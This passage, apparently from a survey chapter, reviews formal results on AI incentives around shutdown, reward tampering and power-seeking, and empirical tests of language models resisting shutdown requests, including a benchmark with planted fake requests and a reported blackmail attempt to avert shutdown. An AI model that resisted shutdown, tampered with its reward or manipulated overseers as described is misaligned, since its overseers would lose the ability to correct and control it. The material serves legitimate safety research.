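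Moser and colleagues assume that the test is a computer program, so their theorem doesn't cover a test that consults a person. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent would want to deceive the test, only that some rewrites would defeat it.

### What is left of options, shutdown and resources

The main theorems about embedded agents concern prediction, cooperation and trust. None of them shows that most goals give an embedded agent reason to keep its options open.

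In Orseau and Ring's model, the orbit argument still applies only to the programmers' choice of an initial program. Suppose the world is deterministic and there are eight possible programs. Each leads to a different complete history, because the program is part of the history. If the values of these histories are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each program has a 1/8 probability of being best. If the robot survives under only two of the programs, the probability that one of those two is best is 1/4. The result depends on how many short programs let the robot survive in that environment.

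The original conclusion extends to the robot's later choices only by analogy. In a deterministic world, the robot's initial program and surroundings already determine what it will do. To compare its options, we have to say what would happen if the same program did something else, and evidential and causal decision theory define this differently.

The closest result for shutdown is the equivalence between the reward-seeking agent and the survival agent. It covers an agent that knows its environment, can fake its reward and would get no reward after a replacement. Thornley's theorem about preferences would also apply to an embedded agent that met all the theorem's conditions. But one condition is that the agent predicts what it would choose at the next step, which is difficult for an agent that has to model itself.

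None of these papers proves a theorem about resources like Benson-Tilsen and Soares's. An embedded robot might have a reason to acquire resources, because its thinking uses parts of the world and a second computer in the workshop might let it plan further ahead. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares assumed that an agent can always hold a resource without risk, and a second computer gives the caretaker or a leak another place to change the robot's program. Moving to the new computer would also be a form of self-modification, so a robot that acts only on proof might leave the computer alone even if using it would help.

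## Which incentives can be ruled out from causal structure alone?

Most of the results so far depend on particular probabilities and payoffs. Designers often know much less about a system, perhaps only which parts can affect which others. Knowing this can be enough to prove that an agent lacks a particular incentive.

### Drawing the off-switch

A causal influence diagram is a set of nodes joined by arrows, with no loops. Decision nodes represent the agent's choices, utility nodes represent what it tries to maximise, and chance nodes represent everything else. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that one variable may directly affect another. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, means that the agent knows the variable at the arrow's start when it decides.

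Suppose the robot decides whether to bolt the hall door. The bolt may stop the caretaker from pressing the switch, and a press may stop the robot from finishing some shelves, which are all it values. The caretaker's location also affects the press, as well as the footsteps that the robot hears before it decides. The diagram contains these paths:

- location → footsteps → decision
- location → press
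- decision → press → shelves → utility

For models with one decision, Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. "Admits" means that at least one model with this diagram has the incentive. The robot may therefore have an instrumental control incentive on the press. It can't have one on the caretaker's location, because no directed path leads there from its decision. The robot might still benefit from moving the caretaker if it could, and the paper calls this value of control.

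In the diagram for the robot that bolted the door against the draught, no arrow runs from the press to the warmth of the hall. The robot therefore has no control incentive over the press, whatever the probabilities are.

A missing path rules out the incentive because giving X the value it would have had after another decision doesn't change expected utility. If the decision can't affect X, that value is the same as the one X already has. If X can't affect utility, changing X makes no difference to utility.

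Designers can use the criterion to look for a safer objective. Everitt and colleagues consider a program that recommends posts and maximises clicks. A path runs from the posts through the user's opinions to the clicks, so the program may have an incentive to change those opinions. If it instead maximises the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions, that path disappears. The path returns if the prediction includes the effect of earlier posts on the user.

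### Why a path doesn't prove an incentive

An arrow means only that one variable may depend on another. The caretaker might have a key and press the switch whether or not the robot bolts the door, or might always finish the shelves after a press, so that the robot loses nothing. The same diagram is correct in both cases, but the robot has no control incentive over the press.

Everitt and colleagues also prove that for any diagram with the required path, some choice of probabilities and payoffs produces the incentive, so no test that uses only the arrows could rule out more incentives. If the path is missing, we can conclude that the incentive is absent only if the designers were right to leave the arrows out.

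### Does absence survive a change of model?

In a diagram with one decision, changing what the agent observes can't create a control incentive where the diagram rules one out. Information links point into the decision, and the diagram has no loops, so none of these links can be on a path that starts at the decision.

Observation matters for a response incentive, which exists when every optimal policy responds to a variable. Designers may want a robot to have a response incentive on a shutdown request. This is possible only if the causal diagram still has a directed path from the request to the robot's decision after they remove information links that can't help the robot. If the robot can't detect the request, there is no such path.

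Observation can also matter for control incentives when the agent decides more than once. Suppose the robot in the two-door building can turn on a lamp above the sign before it chooses a door. The lamp doesn't affect which room is behind which door, so the robot has no reason to turn it on if it can't see the sign. If it can see the sign, a path runs from the lamp to what the robot reads, then through its choice of door to utility. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a general rule for such cases. If every path from a variable to utility passes through the agent's own actions, the agent's only reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative about something else.

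Other agents can create paths that are easy to overlook. In the battery trade, the robot chooses between trading and stealing after the caretaker has stocked the store, so it seems to have no control incentive over the stock. But if the caretaker reads the robot's program before stocking the store, the robot's policy affects the stock. A robot that chose its policy in advance could therefore have that incentive, and the diagram would need a node for that choice. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* describes another such path, which can arise when several agents learn their goals from people. One agent may gain by manipulating another's reward function, because this changes how the other agent behaves.

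Dividing a variable into finer ones can remove a path. In the simplest diagram of an MDP, the action affects the state and the state affects the reward. The switch is part of the state, so an incentive to control it can't be ruled out from this diagram. Separating the switch from the warmth of the hall shows that the draught-proofing robot has no such incentive. If the original diagram was correct, any incentive it ruled out stays ruled out in the finer one. But the finer diagram may raise new questions, such as whether the robot has a reason to protect the mains cable, which can't be answered using a diagram without a node for the cable.

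### Designs that stop an agent changing its reward function

The choice of variables is especially important for reward tampering. Everitt and colleagues point out that a standard MDP can't represent tampering with the reward function, because it doesn't mark any part of the state as the function people built. They therefore add separate variables for the reward function the designers intended and the one the agent has at each step.

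An example is a small grid in which an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds there, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the function itself by stepping on two special tiles, one for each type of object.

A standard agent maximises the rewards it will actually receive, so a path runs from its action through the later reward function to its utility. In the grid, it makes both objects pay and then collects them all. The other designs remove or restrict this path:

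| Design | Remaining reason to influence the reward function or the user's feedback | Behaviour in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Uses its present reward function and foresees later changes | To preserve the function | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its present reward function and ignores later changes | None | Doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds |
| Learns the intended goal from the user | To make the feedback more informative | Visits the user, then collects diamonds |
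| Uses the reward function it would have had under a safe policy | To learn more about that function | Collects diamonds |

The agent that foresees changes to its reward function resembles the realistic agents described earlier. The later reward function no longer affects the agent's utility directly, but still affects it through the agent's later actions. An agent that ignores changes plans as if its present reward function will guide all its later actions, which removes this indirect path too.

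Both results assume that nothing in the world reacts to the reward function, and that the agent's current reward function scores states of the world, not later reward functions. Alice violates the first assumption because she was nice only to an agent with the right goal. The result for the agent that foresees changes also assumes that the reward function provides no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise, the agent might alter the function to learn something from the user's reaction.

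An agent that learns from the user treats the intended goal as a hidden fact that it can't change. But its incentive to gather better evidence could lead it to interrogate the user by force. The designers must also supply an assumption about how feedback relates to the intended goal, because the agent never observes that goal directly. If that assumption is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

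The last design avoids that difficulty by predicting what the user would have done if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and waiting there. But the agent may then ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under that policy. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining a learning process with a design that ignores later changes to that process, so that the user can replace the process if it goes wrong.

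### What partial observability adds

A reward function that can read the true state has no inputs for the agent to corrupt. In a POMDP, the reward function may have to rely on observations, which creates a path from the agent's action through those observations to its reward. Ring and Orseau's delusion box exploits this path. In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only four nearby squares and can add fake diamonds to its own view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. A standard agent exploits the same path here by covering its view with fake diamonds and going to the goal area.

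None of the designs for protecting the reward function necessarily protects its inputs. An agent can leave the function unchanged and still feed it false images. If the agent and the reward function share a camera, covering the lens also deprives the agent of information it may need, which gives it a reason not to do so that it wouldn't have if the cameras were separate.

One remedy is to base the reward on the complete action-observation history. If some deterministic policy reliably completes the task, a function that gives reward only for following that policy will not reward tampering. In the grid, it would reward the agent for moving up, moving right and then stopping. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that designers who knew the right policy would usually find it easier to program it directly.

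Another remedy, proposed by Hibbard, bases the reward on the agent's belief about the hidden state. An agent that knows it taped a picture of a diamond to the lens doesn't believe it has found one. But it might tamper with the model that produces its beliefs. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent has no instrumental reason to influence that model if it plans as if the model will never change, the reward function is fixed and nothing in the world reacts to the model.

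This protects the relationship between the state and the agent's beliefs, but the reward function must still match the way the agent's model represents those beliefs. If one model represents a 90% chance of the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1) and another represents it as (0.1, 0.9), the same reward function would encourage opposite behaviour in the two cases. The observations must also reveal progress on the task at least some of the time. Even when these conditions hold, the design prevents tampering but does not ensure that the reward function describes what people want.

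### When the agent isn't sure what its reward tracks

A causal diagram can't establish that an agent has an incentive to tamper. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent will have one if it learns about its goal from rewards, because no observation can refute the hypothesis that its goal is for the reward to be sent, rather than whatever people meant the reward to indicate.

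Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. From its experience so far, the agent can't tell whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera reads. It can test this by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the paper, so it will conclude that only the camera's reading matters.

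The full argument has six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't start out considering the box hypothesis far more plausible than the camera hypothesis.
4. Testing the hypotheses costs it little.
5. Some course of action would let it take over the world.
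6. It can beat a weaker opponent in any game that it is possible to win.

Whether the second and fourth assumptions hold depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose honest work earns a robot 0.6 per step under either hypothesis. If the camera hypothesis is true, the robot can safely earn 1 per step by covering the lens. It considers this hypothesis 10% likely, and testing it takes one step, in which the robot earns nothing. With 1,000 steps left, testing has an expected total of 999 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6), or about 639, compared with 600 for never testing. With five steps left, the totals are 2.56 for testing and 3 for never testing. Cohen agrees that sufficiently short-sighted agents should not behave as the argument predicts, and says he has designed another agent that violates the second assumption.

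The third assumption can also fail. For a chess program, the hypothesis that winning produces reward is much simpler than the hypothesis that reward comes from a computer somebody could tamper with. Cohen expects the difference in simplicity to be smaller for agents whose work already requires a detailed understanding of computers and cameras.

The last two assumptions lead from tampering to catastrophe. People would probably switch off an agent they caught covering its camera, so the agent would do better to prevent them from intervening. Cohen argues that the agent could always use more energy to make its future rewards slightly more certain, leaving less for people. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, he concludes that such an agent would cause everyone to die. This conclusion holds only if the agent keeps pursuing very small improvements in security. Cohen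 doubts that other advanced agents would prevent the takeover, because they would have the same incentive and could accept an offer of permanently high rewards.

A more basic objection is Turner's view that reward shapes a trained system without becoming its goal. Cohen told the podcast Hear This Idea that an agent facing a series of unfamiliar video games has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about what it should do, and would then try to maximise that observation, whatever its deeper motive. But an agent can use the score to learn a game without valuing a score obtained by cheating, and it would keep playing well where a score-maximiser would take over the scoreboard. The argument therefore depends on how training makes an agent interpret its rewards, not only on how well it can form hypotheses about them.

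### Obeying a human who sees only part of the state

Removing an agent's incentive to influence a shutdown request doesn't ensure that the human makes the right request or that the agent obeys it. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt define these further properties using a diagram that includes the path

agent's first decision → human's request → agent's second decision → shutdown → human's utility

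The diagram can limit what the agent sees before each decision and what the human sees before making a request. An agent's policy is shutdown instructable if it meets the following conditions:

- Obedience: the system is certain to shut down if something sets the request to "shut down", even in situations where the human would not have made that request.
- Vigilance: the policy ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever continuing has a lower expected utility than shutting down, given what the human can observe.
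- Caution: shutting down would give the human an expected utility of at least 0, the level that Carey and Everitt treat as neutral.

A shutdown instructable policy provably gives the human an expected utility of at least 0. When continuing looks worse than shutting down, the human asks for a shutdown and the agent obeys. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good on average. The policy is therefore at least as good as always shutting down, which has an expected utility of at least 0 by the caution condition.

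Caution prevents an agent from making itself indispensable. Suppose a robot rewires the boiler so that only the robot can run it. Letting the robot continue is now worth −5 to the caretaker, but shutting the robot down is worth −20. A vigilant caretaker therefore need not ask for a shutdown, and without that request an obedient robot keeps running.

The guarantee holds under partial observability, but it doesn't ensure the best result. In the File Deletion Game, an assistant that always waits for the human's decision is shutdown instructable but does worse than one that runs legacy code without asking. A human who knows less can still be vigilant, but may have to request shutdown more often.

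An agent can also shut down whenever it should and still not leave the human in control. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite, so it shuts down exactly when the user would be better off without it. But if the user comes to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot's behaviour is worth −1, compared with 0 for shutting down. They prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it remains at least as good as shutdown after every change in the human's values and behaviour that leaves the human vigilant.

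They use these definitions to assess a design called causal indifference. The agent plans for two cases, one where something outside its control sets the request to "shut down" and one where it sets the request to "continue". This removes the path from the agent's first decision to the request, so the agent has no incentive to influence what the human asks for. It still has reason to prepare for both requests, so it avoids building helpers that would ignore a shutdown. But it has no reason to keep the human informed. A robot designed this way might not tell the caretaker about a fire hazard because reporting it would take time away from the shelves.

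Carey and Everitt therefore propose making obedience, vigilance and caution explicit constraints on the agent's policy. If any policy satisfies these constraints, the method finds a shutdown instructable one. However, checking vigilance and caution exactly requires the human's true utility function, and designers who had that could build an agent to maximise it directly. In practice, they would need approximations. For example, AI advisers could debate a plan's merits to help the human stay vigilant, and penalties for large or irreversible effects could encourage caution.

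## Do the results need an agent that plans optimally?

The orbit theorems count the goals for which staying on is optimal, but real systems often don't find the best plan. The proof uses optimality only to show that the robot changes its choice to match when we swap the value of being off with the value of the workshop. Turner and Tadepalli show that many poor planners do this too.

### Retargetable procedures

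A decision procedure here is anything that takes a parameter θ, such as a utility function, and gives the probability of each outcome. It is retargetable from shutdown to staying on if some rearrangement φ of the parameter reverses every choice that favours shutdown. Whenever

p(off | θ) > p(on | θ)

it must also be true that

p(off | φθ) < p(on | φθ)

Suppose n rearrangements each turn every parameter that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on. If the modeller allows all the resulting parameters, and no two rearrangements ever produce the same one, then every orbit contains at least n times as many parameters that favour staying on as favour shutdown.

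In the building example, the robot can submit to the switch at the dock or walk through the hallway to the workshop, the store or the office. Suppose the four resting places are worth 10, 6, 3 and 0 in some order, and the robot is a satisficer that picks at random among the plans worth at least 5. In half of the 24 orderings, off is one of the two good-enough places, so the robot stays on with probability 1/2. In the other half, it is certain to stay on. No ordering makes shutdown more likely than staying on.

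If we raise the threshold to 8, only the best place is good enough, and the robot shuts down in a quarter of the orderings. The same three swaps then give the satisficer the 3/4 guarantee that an optimal planner has. Averaged over all the orderings, the robot stays on with probability 3/4 at either threshold.

Turner and Tadepalli prove the n-to-one result for agents that

- choose the best lottery, with or without a random choice among ties
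- choose the worst lottery
- choose each lottery with a probability that grows exponentially with its expected utility (Boltzmann rationality)
- draw k lotteries at random and take the best of them
- satisfice
- draw at random from the top fraction of lotteries (quantilising).

More generally, the result holds for any rule that chooses using only the lotteries' expected utilities. A robot that always goes to the second-best place stays on for 3/4 of the orderings, and so does one that always goes to the worst.

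The tendency therefore has little to do with pursuing a goal well. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational robot values the four places at 3, 2, 1 and 0 and chooses each with probability proportional to eᵘ, where u is the place's value. If off is worth 3, the robot shuts down 64% of the time. A noisier robot that uses eᵘᐟ⁵ shuts down only 33% of the time in that case, so under every ordering it is more likely to stay on than to shut down. This is because its choices depend less on its goal and three of its four options keep it on.

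The agent does have to choose among outcomes rather than single moves. A robot that picks a destination at random shuts down a quarter of the time, but one that starts at the dock and picks a move at random shuts down half the time. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five first moves. Turner and Tadepalli imagine all of them are fatal except climbing down a ladder. A player that values moves for their own sake will usually choose one of the other four and die, while one that values what happens later will usually climb down.

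### Training as a decision procedure

The theorem can also apply to training that doesn't find an optimal policy. The parameter is then the reward function that engineers use in training, and the outcome is what the trained agent does. The training process must be redirectable, meaning that if some rewards tend to produce robots that shut down, the swapped rewards must tend to produce robots that stay on. The swapped rewards must also be among the rewards being counted.

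The agent does have to be good enough to reach the alternatives. If the robot never learns to find the office, moving the highest reward there doesn't change what it does, so the office doesn't add to n. Similarly, DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room in Montezuma's Revenge, so no change to the rewards for the game's items can make it leave. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms may stay in the first room for a key if keys are worth more than swords. If the two rewards are swapped, it leaves to get a sword.

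Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training algorithms are generally more retargetable, because a good algorithm can teach many different tasks. If so, the tendency to seek power would grow with capability. Most of their argument about trained agents in the game is semi-formal, but they analyse in detail one simple learner that tries the five opening moves, estimates their rewards and settles on the move that looks best. The reward functions that make it favour the other four moves over climbing down outnumber those that do the opposite by at least four to one. They also conjecture that a procedure that approaches optimal planning as it runs will show the same tendency after a finite time.

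They don't yet see how to apply the theorem to POMDPs with infinitely many states. The count still gives every permuted reward function equal weight. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) calls this kind of assumption designer neutrality and argues that it shows at most that designers have to use some judgement.

### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, bring in some of that judgement by starting from one reward function the designers chose. Their training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, designers reward an agent for reaching a coin that is always at the end of the level. The goals of getting the coin and reaching the end both fit this training. When researchers moved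 the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Now suppose a trained robot wakes up in an unfamiliar building, where it can shut down or go to one of three new rooms and stay there. As before, swapping the rewards of these unvisited places gives another goal that fits the training. Krakovna and Kramar count the discounted visits V that the robot can make to a room, with a visit at the next step counting as 1. In their model, the robot collects the reward for being off only once. Shutdown can therefore be optimal only if

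r(off) ≥ V · r(room)

If V is above 1 and rewards aren't negative, swapping the two rewards makes shutdown suboptimal. With n such rooms, the robot avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals, which is 3/4 in this building. Fewer rooms may qualify if the robot is impatient. If γ is 0.5, a room it can enter at the next step has a V of 2, but one that takes an extra step to reach has a V of exactly 1, so it doesn't qualify.

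Because being off is rewarded only once, the tendency is much stronger than the guarantee suggests. If γ is 0.9, V is 10 for each room, so shutting down is optimal only if its reward is at least ten times that of the best room. With independent rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, this happens once in 4,000 draws. If the rewards lay between −1 and 0, shutting down would limit the robot to a single loss and would be optimal about 86% of the time. In the MDPs of Turner and colleagues, where the off state gives a reward at every step, staying on would be optimal 3/4 of the time in both cases.

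Krakovna and Kramar make simplifying assumptions, including non-negative rewards, a high discount factor, and finitely many states and actions. They also assume that the robot can't return from the new situation to any state it saw in training, and that it never saw the off state in training. If the caretaker had switched the robot off during training, a swap could produce a goal that no longer fits the robot's behaviour in training, so the proof wouldn't apply.

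The two remaining assumptions are that the agent learns a goal at all, and that it is equally likely to learn any compatible one, which Thorstad rejects. His 2024 paper also describes a "wise fool" problem, in which the agents in several theorems must be clever enough to overcome human opposition but are modelled as having a very simple kind of mind. Krakovna and Kramar's robot fits this description, since it plans perfectly in the new building but has learned nothing about the value of being switched off there.

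### Reward need not become the goal

Turner and Tadepalli repeat Turner's warning, from a 2022 essay, that reward shapes a trained system without necessarily becoming its goal.

Suppose the caretaker presses a button to reward the robot each time it shelves a box. Each press strengthens whatever in the robot's neural network led to the shelving. The robot might come to want boxes on shelves, or to want the button pressed. It might also have no goal and simply tend to shelve any box it sees. All three robots could earn the same reward in training, but if they could reach the button themselves, only the second would have a direct reason to press it. A network could learn to plan for reward, as the second robot does, but the warning means that we can't infer from the training method that it has.

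The theorem about optimal policies is affected most, because it doesn't describe a robot that isn't maximising its reward. The version about training processes can still hold, because it treats reward as a setting that affects behaviour, whatever goes on inside the agent. But it then has to be shown that swapping the rewards redirects the training. Krakovna and Kramar accept that the learned goal may differ from the training reward, but their result fails for the third robot, which has no goal to draw from the compatible set.

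### What language models do when asked to stop

In the mathematics experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, instructions changed Grok 4's behavior less than any other model's. According to Thorstad, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to allow the shutdown even if this interfered with the task.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines a similar set-up in more detail. The researchers counted Gemini 2.5 Pro as compliant only if it let the shutdown happen at its very next step, so even handing in its answers early counted as a failure. Over 1,000 runs for each version, it complied

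- 7% of the time with no advance instruction about shutdown
- 84% of the time when the user had told it to allow a shutdown
- 100% of the time when the user had also said that this took priority and explained how to comply.

Compliance was also 100% under the original instructions when the shutdown request came after the model had finished its task. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run of this test. The less explicit wording from the earlier experiments produced lower compliance, so small differences in instructions greatly affect whether models comply.

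Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) test more varied work in *ShutdownMod*. They take a record of an agent partway through a task, insert a shutdown request and record the model's next response, without carrying out any commands it proposes. The model can stop, postpone, refuse or first check a digital signature to see whether the request comes from its trusted operator. They use 50 tasks or sessions each from SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' conversations with coding agents). With seven models, six kinds of request and ten points of interruption, this makes 63,000 tests.

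Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller test on the first two sources without the signature check. In a third test, they hid a fake request in a file or query result that the model read during its task, where the right response was to carry on. The results for Terminal-Bench were as follows:

| Model | Didn't comply, with signature check | Didn't comply, without it | Stopped for a fake request |
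|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A model that ignores shutdown requests it can't verify may be resisting its operator or sensibly ignoring a stranger. Fable 5 ignored 23% of the genuine requests and all but one of the fake ones when it couldn't verify them, but it ignored no genuine requests once it could. On SWE-chat, however, about 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed from the signature that the request was authentic.

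Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to rate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. They gave the SWE-chat tests an average of 0.79, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use, and gave both benchmarks about 0.95 or higher. Qwen still failed to comply in 6.1% of the SWE-chat tests, while four of the seven models complied in all of them.

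### Which explanations fit

Much of this behaviour fits Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, applied to a task that the user has just set. Stopping would prevent the model from finishing its work. This explains why resistance disappeared in Google DeepMind's test once the task was complete. It also fits the low rates of non-compliance in *ShutdownMod* when the message said that the requesting team had cancelled the task. These were the lowest rates in all three sources, even though the message didn't explicitly tell the model to stop. On SWE-bench, models were also more likely to carry on near the end of a task, and some wrote that they had nearly finished.

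Uncertainty about what people want explains another part, as it did in the off-switch games. On Terminal-Bench, 39% of the non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious. Most of these came from Qwen, which rarely used the signature check in such cases. Its non-compliance fell from 21.6% near the start of the record to 2.9% near the end, largely because it described requests as suspicious less often. In the mathematics experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in a third of its non-compliant runs without an advance instruction.

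Google DeepMind concludes that its experiment gives little evidence of a survival drive, though it does not rule out a mild one. A commenter under the post argued that the models may still have recognised that avoiding shutdown was useful, but given more weight to explicit instructions. A co-author distinguished narrow instrumental convergence, where shutdown would interrupt the present task, from a general habit of self-preservation that training might produce, and argued that the results require only the narrow kind. The commenter answered that the general kind is just the same reasoning applied to more tasks.

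Both readings predict resistance during a task and obedience to a clear order, so these experiments can't distinguish them from each other or from a mere tendency to carry on working. In the *ShutdownMod* tests without a signature check, 77% of the non-compliant responses continued the task without postponing or refusing the shutdown. When models do give reasons, those may not be their real ones. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) likewise says that a choice to keep running in its tests doesn't demonstrate a goal of self-preservation. It also cites research on models that act to preserve another model, behavior that a wish to finish their own task may not explain.

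None of these rates tests the counting theorems, which concern the share of reward functions that would lead to shutdown avoidance. Qwen's 11.7% is a frequency across tasks and requests for one trained model. Testing retargetability would require training the same system many times with permuted rewards. Testing Krakovna and Kramar's result would require a shutdown choice unlike anything in training, which is hard to arrange for models whose training data includes a lot of text about shutdown.

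Biyani and colleagues note that their models pursued only goals from the prompt, and that goals acquired in training might produce more resistance. They suggest testing models deliberately trained to have bad goals. Their method would also miss an agent that stopped its operator from asking for a shutdown. Thorstad describes an Anthropic experiment that showed this kind of behavior, in which Claude 4 tried to blackmail a fictional supervisor into cancelling a planned shutdown.
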